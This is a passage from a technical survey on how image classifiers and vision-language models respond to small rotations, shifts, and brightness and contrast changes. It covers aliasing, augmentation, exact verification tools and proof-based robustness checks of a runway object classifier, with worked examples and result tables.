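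Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, found the same weakness in a system that estimates an aircraft's position from a runway image. A neural network locates the four runway corners, and a geometric solver converts them into a position. An error of more than 1,000 metres counts as a failure. Gradient search did no better than random sampling when only the camera's roll angle varied, and did worse when contrast varied too. GeoRobust, Wang and colleagues' search tool, caused the most failures at every range of angles. With rolls of up to 30 degrees and strong contrast changes, almost all of the 100 test images could be made to fail.

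GeoRobust divides the range into boxes, tests the centre of each, and splits the boxes that could still contain the worst setting into thirds. It sets the other boxes aside only for the current round, and Wang and colleagues base their guarantee of finding the worst case on the fact that it eventually splits every box. Theau and Ducoffe report that ten rounds cut the area under consideration by more than 80%, but they overstate the result when they describe the discarded regions as mathematically safe. The remaining 20% is the area still under consideration and doesn't measure the fraction of settings that cause violations.

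Engstrom and colleagues plotted the rotation angles that cause failures for 50 random images from each dataset, and failing and safe angles often alternate. A single "breaking angle" for an image can therefore mislead, because a network that fails at 8 degrees may classify the image correctly at 10 and fail again at 16.

One likely cause is aliasing, the distortion caused by sampling a detailed signal too coarsely. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, trace it to subsampling. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so its internal responses should move with the object. But many layers subsample, keeping only every second response or fewer.

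Suppose a filter outputs 1 when it is centred on a feature and 0 otherwise, and the next layer keeps only the outputs at even positions. A feature at position 6 then adds 1 to the total of the kept outputs, but the same feature at position 7 adds nothing. A blunter filter, which outputs 1 at the centre and ½ one pixel to either side, avoids this problem. The feature still adds 1 when it is at position 6, and when it is at position 7 it adds ½ at position 6 and ½ at position 8, for the same total of 1.

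In general, the total stays constant if the sampling rate is at least twice the highest frequency in the responses. Trained networks violate this condition, and the effect builds up with depth. Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on different layers of three networks and found that a one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of the labels in early layers, but a larger share in deeper ones. InceptionResNetV2 subsamples by a factor of 60 overall, so exact invariance should hold for only one shift in 3,600 (60²).

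A rotation moves different parts of the image by different amounts. As the angle grows, each part moves in and out of alignment with the sampling positions, and the predicted label can switch back and forth.

### Training on random rotations and shifts

The augmented ImageNet network has 65.96% accuracy on clean images, 68.60% on randomly transformed ones and 32.90% under the worst transformation on the grid for each image. Random rotations and shifts don't lower its average accuracy, but in the worst case it is only 1.5 percentage points better than the standard network. Half of the images it classifies correctly when clean are misclassified under at least one transformation on the grid, compared with 59% for the standard network. On shifts alone it is less accurate than the standard network, with 45.72% against 60.42%.

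Augmentation directly optimizes the average. Each training step uses one random setting per image, so a setting influences training in proportion to how often it comes up. If training cut every image's violation fraction from 20% to 2%, random accuracy would rise by 18 points, but grid accuracy would stay at zero as long as each image still had one failing grid point.

It is harder to explain why the augmented network does better on transformed images than on clean ones. The lack of untransformed images in its training does not seem enough to explain this, because Engstrom and colleagues trained another ImageNet network only on transformed images, and it reached 76.14% on clean ones. For this second network, they drew ten random settings per training image and used the one with the highest loss, which made training about six times as slow. Its random accuracy was 73.19%, 4.6 points above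 the augmented network's, and its grid accuracy was 52.76%, 20 points above. Training against pixel attacks brought no comparable gain.

The network can also classify several slightly rotated and shifted copies of the image it receives and return the most common label. This vote corrects an error if the network classifies most nearby rotations and shifts correctly. Voting raised the best grid accuracy from 52.76% to 56.45% on ImageNet and from 71.15% to 81.52% on CIFAR-10. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, which lacked the special training, voting lowered clean accuracy from 92.62% to 80.37%.

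Rotating and shifting also push parts of the picture out of the frame, so the network might fail because it is missing information. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues put a black border around every image, wide enough to keep the whole picture in the frame, and trained new networks on the bordered images. The standard ImageNet network then had 73.60% accuracy on clean images, 46.59% on randomly transformed ones and 15.38% on the grid. All three figures are lower than without the border, so lost content cannot be the main cause. On CIFAR-10, however, the border raised random accuracy from 60.93% to 70.23% and grid accuracy from 2.80% to 6.55%.

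A network's robustness to rotation can also depend heavily on what fills the empty corners. A CIFAR-10 network trained on augmented images with black corners had 59.87% grid accuracy with black corners but 40.55% when a mirror image of the picture filled them. A network trained with mirrored corners had 53.95% on mirrored corners and 41.46% on black ones. Alternating between the two in training gave 52.60% and 56.95%.

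### Shifts of a single pixel

A one-pixel shift is invisible to a person and much smaller than the spacing of the 775-point grid. Azulay and Weiss measured its effect on six networks with 1,000 ImageNet images. They cut a random square out of each photograph and resized it to the network's input size, then did the same with the square moved by one pixel. This changed between 5% and 14% of the labels. When they instead shrank the whole photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, between 11% and 29% of the labels changed.

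These figures are averages, because the researchers did not search for a bad shift. The often-quoted 30% applies to the black background, which did not appear in the networks' training data. Two copies of the same design, trained for different software packages, can also have very different violation fractions. The gap was largest for ResNet-50, where one copy changed 6.1% of its labels on the cropped squares and the other changed 14%.

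Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, repeated the test on larger models and reported both the average and the worst case. "Consistency" is the probability that a random image keeps its output under a random allowed shift, which is 1 minus the mean violation fraction. "Adversarial robustness" is the share of images that keep their output under every allowed shift. They moved a 224-pixel window across a 256-pixel image, so that one column of pixels left the picture as another entered, as when a camera turns slightly. Whole-pixel moves need no interpolation, so blur can't explain the changes in output. They used 1,000 ImageNet images in which the object stays inside every window.

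The table converts their results into failures, meaning changed labels.

| Model | Random shift, up to 1 pixel | Any shift, up to 1 pixel | Random shift, up to 9 pixels | Any shift, up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 8.4% | 30.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 34.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 14.4% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 4.1% | 15.8% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 12.3% |

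OpenCLIP was trained on two billion captioned images, and DINOv2 on a very large collection without labels. AFC is a convolutional network whose design removes aliasing. OpenCLIP does no better than the much older ResNet-50, so a large training set does not guarantee stability. On the images where DINOv2 fails at all, it fails on about 37% of the one-pixel shifts (the first column divided by the second). With shifts of up to nine pixels, this share falls to 26%, but more than twice as many images have at least one failure.

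The paper's abstract reports that a one-pixel shift changes the "predicted image representation" for about 40% of images, a much higher figure. Shifman and Weiss took the list of numbers that a model computes for an image and used it to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class. They counted a violation whenever a shift changed which picture was most similar, whether or not the label changed. By this standard, DINOv2 fails on 15% of random one-pixel shifts, and 38% of images have at least one failing shift. The same model and shifts therefore give 2.4%, 6.6%, 15% or 38%, depending on what counts as a violation and whether one averages or takes the worst case.

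Their remedy scores every 140-pixel window in the image and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. The 224-pixel image contains 85 × 85 such windows. The image and its one-pixel shifts together contain 87 × 87, of which 83 × 83 appear in every version. If the highest-scoring window is one of these shared windows, the network receives identical input each time. The chance of this is (83/87)², or 91%, if the highest-scoring window is equally likely to be anywhere. In tests with DINOv2, 98.7% of labels stayed the same under every one-pixel shift, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%.

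Transformers, the design behind DINOv2 and most recent vision models, have another source of sensitivity because they cut the image into non-overlapping square patches, and a small shift changes the contents of every patch. Shifman and Weiss found that DINOv2's probability for the correct label oscillates as the image shifts, and they attribute this to the patches. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats the position of the patch grid as an extra variable and averages the model's outputs over several positions.

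Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, changed the network's design instead. They filtered out high frequencies before each subsampling step and used a form of attention (the operation by which a transformer combines its patches) whose output shifts exactly as its input does. They tested cyclic shifts, in which pixels leaving on one side return on the other, on a 13 × 13 grid reaching six pixels each way. The ordinary network, XCiT-Small, had 82.0% clean accuracy, kept 91.4% of its labels under a random shift and had 70.9% accuracy in the worst case. The alias-free version had 81.8% clean accuracy, kept 99.5% of its labels and had 81.3% accuracy in the worst case. The worst case improved along with the average, unlike with augmentation on ImageNet, because the change removes a cause of the failures instead of making them rarer. The new design also raised the training time from 69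 to 487 hours. The alias-free network beat the others under realistic shifts too, although its design gives no guarantee for such shifts.

Rotation remains harder than shifting. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested DINOv2 on segmentation, which assigns every pixel to an object class. DINOv2 scored 0.762 on unaltered images, 0.760 after a cyclic shift and 0.456 after a quarter-turn. These scores are averages, so the 0.760 doesn't show how many individual images the model segments badly after at least one shift.

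### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) counted how often small changes to the image altered the answer. They shifted images sideways cyclically by 4 to 16 pixels and rotated them 30 degrees to the left and right, enlarging the frame so that nothing was cut off. The table gives the share of altered images with a changed answer, then the share of original images for which at least one setting changed the answer.

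| Model | Shifts: average | Shifts: at least once | Rotations: average | Rotations: at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% | 8% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% | 8% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% | 8% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% | 14% | 30% |
| InternVL | 5% | 14% | 12% | 21% |

The first two models answered questions about 560 images, and the others answered questions about a larger set from the same benchmark. All are older than the leading models of late 2026.

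With only two rotations, the share of images affected at least once is at most twice the average. GPT-4o and Gemini come very close to that limit, so when one rotation changed the answer for an image, the other almost always left it unchanged. This resembles the scattered intervals in the 2017 experiment. Some changes are legitimate, since the correct answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?" depends on the rotation, but answers also changed for many questions unrelated to orientation.

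GPT-4o changed 8% of its answers under each of five alterations, namely shifts, rotations, padding and two kinds of scaling. Such different alterations are unlikely to be equally harmful, so part of the 8% may be variation between runs on the same image, which hosted models can show even with random sampling switched off. Asking each question twice about the unaltered image would measure this variation, and subtracting it would give a cleaner violation fraction.

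Stable answers are also more likely to be correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79% of all questions correctly and 88% of those where visual changes never altered its answer. Those questions made up 71% of the total, so its accuracy on the rest was about 56%.

Results also depend on how familiar the subject is. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether six vision-language models recognise a character after a change of size. They were nearly perfect on printed and handwritten English letters but much weaker on Omniglot, which contains characters from many less familiar alphabets. This fits Azulay and Weiss's 2018 argument that augmentation teaches invariance only for images similar to those in the training set. A violation fraction measured on everyday photographs may therefore be too low for unusual ones.

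*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), the broadest recent test, ran 11 openly available models, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, on 133 kinds and strengths of image change. On MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the picture, between 64% and 90% of the mild changes lowered a model's accuracy by at most one percentage point. But the worst mild change lowered it by up to 10.8 points, and the worst change of any strength by up to 34. How severe a change looked did not reliably predict how much it lowered accuracy. Strong darkening lowered it by 1.6 points on average, while a slight blur resembling frosted glass lowered it by 8.1.

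Saxena and colleagues use a less strict "worst case" than Engstrom and colleagues use on the 775-point grid. Saxena and colleagues pick the single change that gives the lowest average accuracy over all images. Engstrom and colleagues pick the most harmful setting separately for each image and then average, which can never give a higher accuracy and usually gives a much lower one. Suppose each of 100 images fails at exactly one of 100 settings, and each at a different one. Every setting then has 99% accuracy, so the worst case is 99% by the first method and zero by the second.

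## Exact fractions for brightness and contrast

Testing a network on a grid of settings can miss failures between them. VeriVis avoids this problem for brightness and contrast, but only if the software rounds every pixel to a whole grey level. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) removed the need for rounding in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Their algorithm, ExactLine, computes the output of a piecewise-linear network at every point on a straight line through its input space. Such a network is a linear function plus a constant on each of many regions, so the line divides into finitely many pieces, and the output changes at a constant rate along each piece.

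A brightness shift b moves an image along a straight line, so ExactLine can find the exact intervals of b where the predicted class differs from the original prediction. If all values of b are weighted equally, the fraction of the range that these intervals cover is the violation fraction V. Sotoudeh and Thakur used ExactLine for other purposes and report no violation fractions, but computing V from the intervals takes only a little arithmetic.

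### From crossings to a fraction

A unit in such a network usually computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result z through the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The unit is linear except at z = 0. Along a line from an input Q to an input R, z changes steadily from z_Q to z_R, so it passes through zero at most once, at

t = −z_Q / (z_R − z_Q)

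where t runs from 0 at Q to 1 at R. If t comes out below 0 or above 1, the crossing lies beyond the ends of the line and ExactLine ignores it.

ExactLine finds the crossings of all first-layer units and cuts the line there. Within a piece, none of these units switches on or off, so the values they pass to the second layer also move along a straight line. The same formula then gives the second layer's crossings, and so on through the network. Proportions stay the same from layer to layer, so if a deeper unit switches halfway between the values it receives at the two ends of a piece, the switch lies halfway along that piece of the original line.

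Take an image with two pixels, x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.6, and shifts from −0.3 to 0.3. The network has two units and a score that is positive for the correct class:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.2)

h₂ = ReLU(0.5 − x₂)

score = 0.1 − h₁ − h₂

At b = −0.3 the two sums inside the ReLUs are −0.8 and 0.2, and at b = 0.3 they are 0.4 and −0.4. The first unit therefore crosses zero at t = 0.8/1.2 = 2/3, which is b = 0.1. The second crosses at t = 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, which is b = −0.1. Only four shifts need evaluating:

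| Shift b | x₁ + x₂ − 1.2 | 0.5 − x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| −0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

Between neighbouring rows the score is linear. It rises from −0.1 to 0.1 over the first piece, crossing zero in the middle, at b = −0.2. It stays at 0.1 over the second piece, then falls to −0.3 over the third, crossing zero a quarter of the way along, at b = 0.15. The violations are the shifts below −0.2 and above 0.15, which gives V = (0.1 + 0.15)/0.6 = 41.7%.

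The intervals don't depend on the weighting. If small shifts are more common, and the weight falls linearly from a peak at b = 0 to zero at −0.3 and 0.3, the same two intervals give V = 18.1%.

### How many pieces there are

A line can cross each unit's zero point only once, so a layer of d units cuts it into at most d + 1 pieces. The next layer can cut each of these again, so l layers give at most on the order of d^l pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur compare this with a method by Xiang and colleagues that handles full-dimensional regions by going through every on-off pattern of the units. One layer has 2^d patterns, and l layers can produce up to (2^d)^l. For three layers of 100 units, the limit is about a million pieces for the line and about 10^90 patterns for the region.

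Real counts are much lower because most units never switch along a given line. Sotoudeh and Thakur drew lines from a black image to CIFAR-10 test images to calculate how much each pixel contributed to the output. Every point on such a line is the test image with all its pixel values multiplied by the same factor between 0 and 1, so the line is also a contrast change. Excluding some outliers, the lines averaged about 2,600 pieces in the smallest of three convolutional networks and 14,000 in the largest.

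*SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021), a paper on an extended version of the tool, gives timings for these three networks. On a desktop processor, 100 lines took 21 seconds for the smallest network and 616 seconds for the largest, or about 0.2 to 6 seconds per line. In 2019, a single line could take over an hour for ImageNet networks, mainly because of large max-pooling layers. These layers keep only the biggest value in each small window, so they cut the line whenever a different value becomes the biggest.

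The counts also weaken the idea that networks are nearly linear around an image. Sotoudeh and Thakur found many linear pieces on the line from an image to an adversarial version of it, and the gradients along that line differed from the gradient at the start by more than 250% on average. This doesn't contradict the √d theory, which needs a flat decision boundary rather than a linear output. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in the input, so analysing them also takes less computation.

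An exact calculation may not be worth the effort for brightness alone, because VeriVis already covers images stored in whole grey levels and random sampling gives a good estimate for others. But ten thousand random shifts have a 37% chance of missing a violating interval that takes up a ten-thousandth of the range, while ExactLine finds such an interval, apart from small rounding errors.

### A missed region in a collision-avoidance network

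ACAS Xu advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Sotoudeh and Thakur examined a neural network version, which receives a few numbers describing the encounter with another plane and outputs one of five advisories, such as "weak left" or "strong left". Along one line of inputs, they varied the distance to a plane approaching head-on. Sampled points showed an unbroken stretch of "weak left", but ExactLine found a region of "strong left" inside it.

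Repeating the calculation on many lines revealed a larger problem. In a sizeable area behind the aircraft, the network could advise a weak left turn when an intruder was on the left, turning the aircraft towards it. A denser sample might have found both faults, but we can't know beforehand how dense it has to be. The "strong left" region must have been narrower than the gap between samples, so it would add little to a violation fraction, but it could matter a great deal to a pilot.

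### Brightness and contrast together

Changing contrast and brightness together turns the image x into (1 + c)x + b. As c and b vary, the images fill a flat two-dimensional patch in pixel space, and the violations on that patch form polygons. The map from settings to images is affine, so it preserves ratios of areas. Under a uniform weighting of the settings, V is the area of the violating polygons divided by the area of the patch.

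SyReNN can compute these polygons, describing each by its corners in order around the edge. If a unit's weighted sum is positive at some corners and negative at others, SyReNN cuts the polygon in two along the line where the sum is zero, applying the crossing formula to the two edges the line crosses. It repeats the cuts, layer by layer, until no unit changes sign inside any polygon. *When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey, explains that proving the output is always safe then only requires checking the corners. To get V, one also cuts each polygon where the score changes sign and adds up the areas on the violating side.

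In the two-pixel example, let the contrast change c run from −0.1 to 0.1, with b between −0.3 and 0.3 as before. Violations occur if b > 0.15 − c/2 or b < −0.2 − 0.6c. These two regions are trapezoids with areas 0.03 and 0.02, out of a total area of 0.12, so V is again 41.7%. For a fixed contrast change, the fraction falls linearly from 43.3% at c = −0.1 to 40% at c = 0.1, so its average equals its value at c = 0.

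Sotoudeh and Thakur tested SyReNN on eight two-dimensional slices of the ACAS Xu inputs. It divided each slice into between 30,769 and 38,965 pieces in 10 to 13 seconds. They compared it with DeepPoly, which proves bounds on a network's output over a whole region but can leave the network's decision in that region unresolved. With each slice divided into 625 cells, DeepPoly took 8 to 10 seconds and left most of the area of interest unresolved. With 10,000 cells, it took 128 to 153 seconds, and the boundaries were still imprecise.

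*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computed exact slices of larger networks. It found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds for a network with one layer of 1,000 units. That is about a quarter of 500,501, the most regions that 1,000 straight lines can make in a plane. Deeper networks take longer. For VGG-16, SplineCam took about seven minutes to find roughly 1,000 regions, about 400 times as long per region. Humayun and colleagues describe SplineCam as the first fast, exact method for computing two-dimensional slices of many kinds of network, although SyReNN had computed such slices two years earlier.

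Adding a third parameter is difficult in practice because a solid shape in three or more dimensions has faces of several kinds to keep track of, whereas a polygon's edges follow from the order of its corners. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried this and found the overhead too large. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) still lists an efficient extension of SplineCam to higher dimensions as future work.

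*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general formula for small problems. It adds up the weight of every linear piece on which a ReLU network's output stays below a chosen value. If the output is the score and the chosen value is zero, the sum is V. The weighting can be any piecewise polynomial on a box, including the peaked one that gave 18.1%. The paper's example uses a network with only 12 units and two inputs, the length and width of an iris flower's sepals.

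The number of pieces in this method is at most on the order of n^(pL), where n is the width of the widest layer, L is the number of layers and p is the number of inputs. For brightness and contrast, p can be 2 instead of the number of pixel values. The adjusted image, (1 + c)x + b, is linear in c and b, and so are the first layer's weighted sums, so one can rewrite the network with c and b as its only inputs. With three layers of 100 units, the limit is then 10^12 pieces, compared with 10^18,432 when the inputs are all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image.

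All these exact calculations require a piecewise-linear network. In 2021, Sotoudeh and Thakur reported that nearly all the leading image-recognition models supplied with the PyTorch software library were piecewise linear. Transformers are not, because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and passes the results through exponentials. SplineCam is still used on piecewise-linear networks. For example, *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses it to show a slice of a four-layer ReLU network.

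For networks with smooth units, Kofnov and colleagues build one ReLU network whose output is never lower than the original's and another whose output is never higher. Where a unit's curve bends upwards, for example, straight lines joining points on the curve lie above it, and tangents lie below. The true fraction lies between those for the two ReLU networks, and using more line segments narrows the gap. They tested the method only on small tables of measurements, such as the iris data, so it is far from ready for a large vision transformer.

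### Clipping bends the path, and rotation curves it

The two-pixel calculations assumed that no pixel reaches black or white. Pixel values that would go past these limits are clipped. Clipping is piecewise-linear, so it bends the path but leaves it as a chain of straight segments. Clipping a value z to the interval from 0 to 1 gives ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), so adding this formula as an extra layer in front of the network makes the calculation exact again. For brightness, this adds only a modest amount of computation, because pixels with the same grey level reach the limit at the same shift. If an image is stored in 256 grey levels, clipping can bend the path at no more than 511 shifts, however many pixels the image has.

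Ignoring the clipping can give a badly wrong answer. For the same two pixels and the score x₂ − x₁ − 0.1, any brightness shift without clipping leaves the score at 0.1, so V is zero. With clipping, x₂ stops at 1 when b reaches 0.4, while x₁ keeps rising. The score is then 0.5 − b, which is negative when b is above 0.5. At the dark end, x₁ stops at 0 first, and the score is negative when b is below −0.5. For shifts from −0.6 to 0.6, V is therefore 0.2/1.2, or 16.7%.

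A sideways shift under bilinear interpolation also follows a chain of straight segments, because the mix of neighbouring pixels changes linearly until the shift reaches the next whole pixel. Shifts of up to ten pixels to the right therefore form ten segments, and ExactLine could compute their exact violation fraction. This doesn't work for independent horizontal and vertical shifts u and v. Each new pixel then mixes four neighbours with weights such as (1 − u)(1 − v), and the product uv makes the surface of shifted images curved.

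Rotation gives a curve even with one parameter, because the positions of the pixels depend on the sine and cosine of the angle. A unit's weighted sum can then cross zero several times between two angles, so the crossing formula no longer applies. Running ExactLine on a straight line between two rotated images would give an exact answer for the wrong images, because the halfway point is a blend of the two pictures rather than the picture rotated by the angle in between. Smaller steps reduce the error, but a certificate also needs a proved limit on the remaining error, such as the pixel bounds of Balunović and colleagues.

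### Straight lines inside a generative model

A generative model, a network that produces images, can turn a complicated change into a straight line. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) used autoencoders for this in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers (32 or 64 here) and a decoder that turns the list back into a picture. They encoded a photograph of a face and its mirror image and drew a straight line between the two lists. Decoding the points along this line gives pictures of the head at intermediate angles.

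If the decoder is piecewise-linear, the line becomes a chain of straight segments in pixel space, and ExactLine can follow it through the decoder and then a classifier. Each segment keeps a weight equal to its share of the original line, regardless of its length in pixel space. In the paper's illustration, one segment is less than a quarter as long as its neighbour, yet both have a weight of 0.2.

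Hanspal (2023) notes in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* that exact checking of this kind reportedly doesn't scale beyond small networks. Decoders that generate detailed images produce very many segments, so Mirman and colleagues replaced runs of short segments with boxes that enclose them, giving each box the combined weight of its segments. A box wholly on the correct side of the decision boundary counts towards both the lower and upper bounds on the fraction of correct outputs, while a box that straddles the boundary counts only towards the upper bound. The remaining segments still contribute exactly.

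They called this method ApproxLine. *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) presents the final version, renamed GenProve. The 2020 experiments used 100 pairs of celebrity photographs, a decoder with 74,128 units and a 24,676-unit detector for 40 attributes, such as baldness. The upper and lower bounds were less than 0.002 apart on average, and computing them took under 30 seconds. The exact calculation often ran out of memory on a 12-gigabyte graphics card. It succeeded on a smaller task with handwritten digits, but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine.

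Random sampling often hit the 60-second time limit, but Mirman and colleagues set a strict test. They required 99.99% confidence and an interval no wider than 0.002, which takes about two million runs if the true fraction is around 16%.

In another test, a face's code was moved in the direction that adds a moustache, and 30 of the 40 attributes provably stayed the same along the whole path. The detector's "no beard" attribute kept its original value on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path, so its violation fraction is between 16.472% and 16.478%. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) also describes image changes as directions in a generative model's compressed space, and covers a wider range of them.

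Such a figure is exact only for the decoder's pictures. If the decoder draws a beard along with the moustache, the detector is right to change its output, and the violation comes from the decoder's error. Equal steps along the line also may not turn the head by equal amounts. If half of the line covers only the last few degrees, V gives those degrees half of the weight.

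## Proven bounds for a runway object classifier

ExactLine traces a network's output along every piece of a line. Most verification programs do a simpler check, which is whether any allowed change can alter the output. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) reports thousands of these checks on a prototype network from Airbus. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects that such proofs will probably become a way to show that a network meets its rules.

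The network identifies objects seen from an aircraft moving on the ground. Its images come from video recorded on 400 flights. Airbus cut out squares of 224 by 224 pixels around the objects and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels in greyscale. The four classes are aircraft, vehicle, person and "negative", meaning no object. The network has about 8,000 ReLU units and classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%).

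The verifier, Marabou, takes a network, a set of inputs and a forbidden output. It finds an input in the set that produces the forbidden output, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. Here the forbidden output was any class other than the correct one. Elboher and colleagues allowed 6.25 hours per query and 80 hours per image.

The tests covered brightness shifts, noise within a pixel box, and contrast changes, which here multiply each pixel's distance from a fixed grey level of 0.2585 by a factor c.

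Elboher and colleagues put an extra layer in front of the network so that any verifier that can handle noise can also handle brightness and contrast. For brightness, the layer takes the original pixels and a number b, which it adds to each pixel. The pixels are held fixed to check brightness alone, or allowed to vary to check brightness and noise together. For contrast, the layer's only input is c, and it computes each pixel as 0.2585 + c(x − 0.2585), where x is the pixel's original value. Contrast can't be combined with noise this way because c would multiply pixel values that also vary, and verifiers typically support only linear operations.

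Neither formula clips pixel values to the valid range, so the proofs cover some images that no camera could store and omit the clipped images a camera would store instead. Two more ReLU units per pixel would add the clipping.

### Nested ranges save most of the calls

If the network is safe for all brightness shifts up to 0.3 either way, it is also safe for all shifts up to 0.2, because the larger range contains the smaller one. This holds even when failures are scattered. An image might fail at a shift of 0.1 and pass at 0.3, but the network is still not safe for all shifts up to 0.3, because that range includes 0.1.

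To test changes in contrast, Elboher and colleagues used binary search over nine ranges, from ±0.1 to ±0.9 around c = 1. They first tested all 1,145 correctly classified images at ±0.5. The 839 that passed went on to ±0.7, and the 306 that failed went down to ±0.2. The search took an average of 3.4 calls per image instead of nine.

Noise and brightness form a grid, with five noise levels from 0 to 0.2 and six brightness ranges from 0 to ±0.5. The algorithm starts at the highest noise level and the narrowest brightness range. If Marabou finds a failure, all wider brightness ranges at that noise level also fail, so the algorithm moves to the next lower noise level. If Marabou proves safety, all lower noise levels at that brightness range are also safe, so the algorithm moves to the next wider brightness range.

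Each answer completes a row or a column, so an m by m grid needs at most 2m − 1 calls instead of m², and the five-by-six grid needs at most ten instead of 30. In practice Marabou needed about 12 calls per image, because a call that times out gives no information about other cells. The algorithm still avoided 59% of the calls.

### What Marabou proved

The table gives the number of images with each result when only one kind of change is allowed. The contrast results cover 1,145 images. The brightness and noise results cover 1,097, because the analysis of the other 48 ran out of time.

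| Change | Range | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness | ±0.3 | 1,013 | 84 | 0 |
| Brightness | ±0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.9 | 241 | 901 | 3 |
| Noise | ±0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise | ±0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Noise | ±0.2 | 2 | 1,087 | 8 |

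Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. Noise of up to 0.1 per pixel includes the case where every pixel shifts by the same 0.1, so the network had to be at least as vulnerable to noise as to brightness. The number of safe images dropped from 1,073 to 14, and the size of that drop was not certain in advance.

At ±0.5, 27% of images fail for contrast and 13% for brightness, even though the contrast range changes a pixel's value by at most 0.37 and the brightness range changes it by up to 0.5. The paper nevertheless describes the network's robustness to brightness and contrast as similar.

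The result for the widest contrast range, ±0.9, is harder to interpret because the 241 images that pass may belong mostly to one class. The range extends down to c = 0.1, which is close to c = 0, where every image would become the same flat grey and get the same label.

Noise was harder to verify than brightness or contrast, as the undecided column shows. Brightness and contrast each have one free number, and Marabou settled almost every question about them. Noise has 1,024 free numbers, one per pixel, and at ±0.05 about half of the images remained undecided. Successful proofs also took longer for noise, averaging 315 seconds at ±0.05 and 1,887 seconds at ±0.1, compared with 70 to 84 seconds for brightness alone.

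A brightness shift changes an image along a single dimension, but adding even a little independent noise to each pixel means the verifier must consider all 1,024 input dimensions. Marabou proved 988 images robust to brightness shifts of up to 0.4, but only 69 when each pixel could also vary by 0.05.

### The largest safe range is not a fraction

For each image, this procedure finds the largest range on the list that Marabou can prove safe. The median range for contrast is ±0.6. Each image's range depends only on the failure closest to the original image, whereas the violation fraction V counts all the failures.

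Suppose one image fails only when c is between 0.68 and 0.69, and another fails whenever c differs from 1 by more than 0.3. Both are safe at ±0.3 and fail at ±0.4. But over the full range of ±0.9, V is 0.6% for the first image and 67% for the second.

The second image is the worst possible case for its safe range. If an image is safe up to r and the full range extends to R, then under a uniform weighting

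V ≤ 1 − r/R

Averaging this limit over the published counts gives a mean violation fraction of at most 35% for contrast changes up to ±0.9, although 79% of images fail somewhere in that range. For brightness changes up to ±0.5, the limit is 7.5%, and 13% of images fail somewhere in the range. The counts give no useful lower limit because each failure Marabou reports is a single setting. An exact line method could compute V itself, since the network uses ReLU units and both changes move the image along a straight line.

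### Bounding the fraction cell by cell

A verifier can also give a lower limit if it splits the range into small cells and checks each one separately. If no setting in a cell breaks the requirement, the cell is safe. If no setting in the cell satisfies the requirement, the whole cell is violating. A single failure is not enough to make a cell violating, because other settings in the cell may pass.

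A cell stays undecided if it contains both safe settings and violations, or if the verifier can't prove that its settings are all safe or all violations. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) already uses proofs that every setting in a region is a violation to construct ranges of geometric settings that fool a network.

Suppose that out of 16 equal cells, 9 are safe, 3 are violating and 4 are undecided. The violating cells make up 3/16 of the range, and the undecided ones could add at most 4/16, so V lies between 18.75% and 43.75%. Halving the undecided cells can narrow these limits. If four of the eight halves turn out safe, two violating and two undecided, V lies between 25% and 31.25%. These limits are certain, unlike an estimate from random settings. For a non-uniform weighting, the limits are calculated from the cells' weights instead of their lengths.

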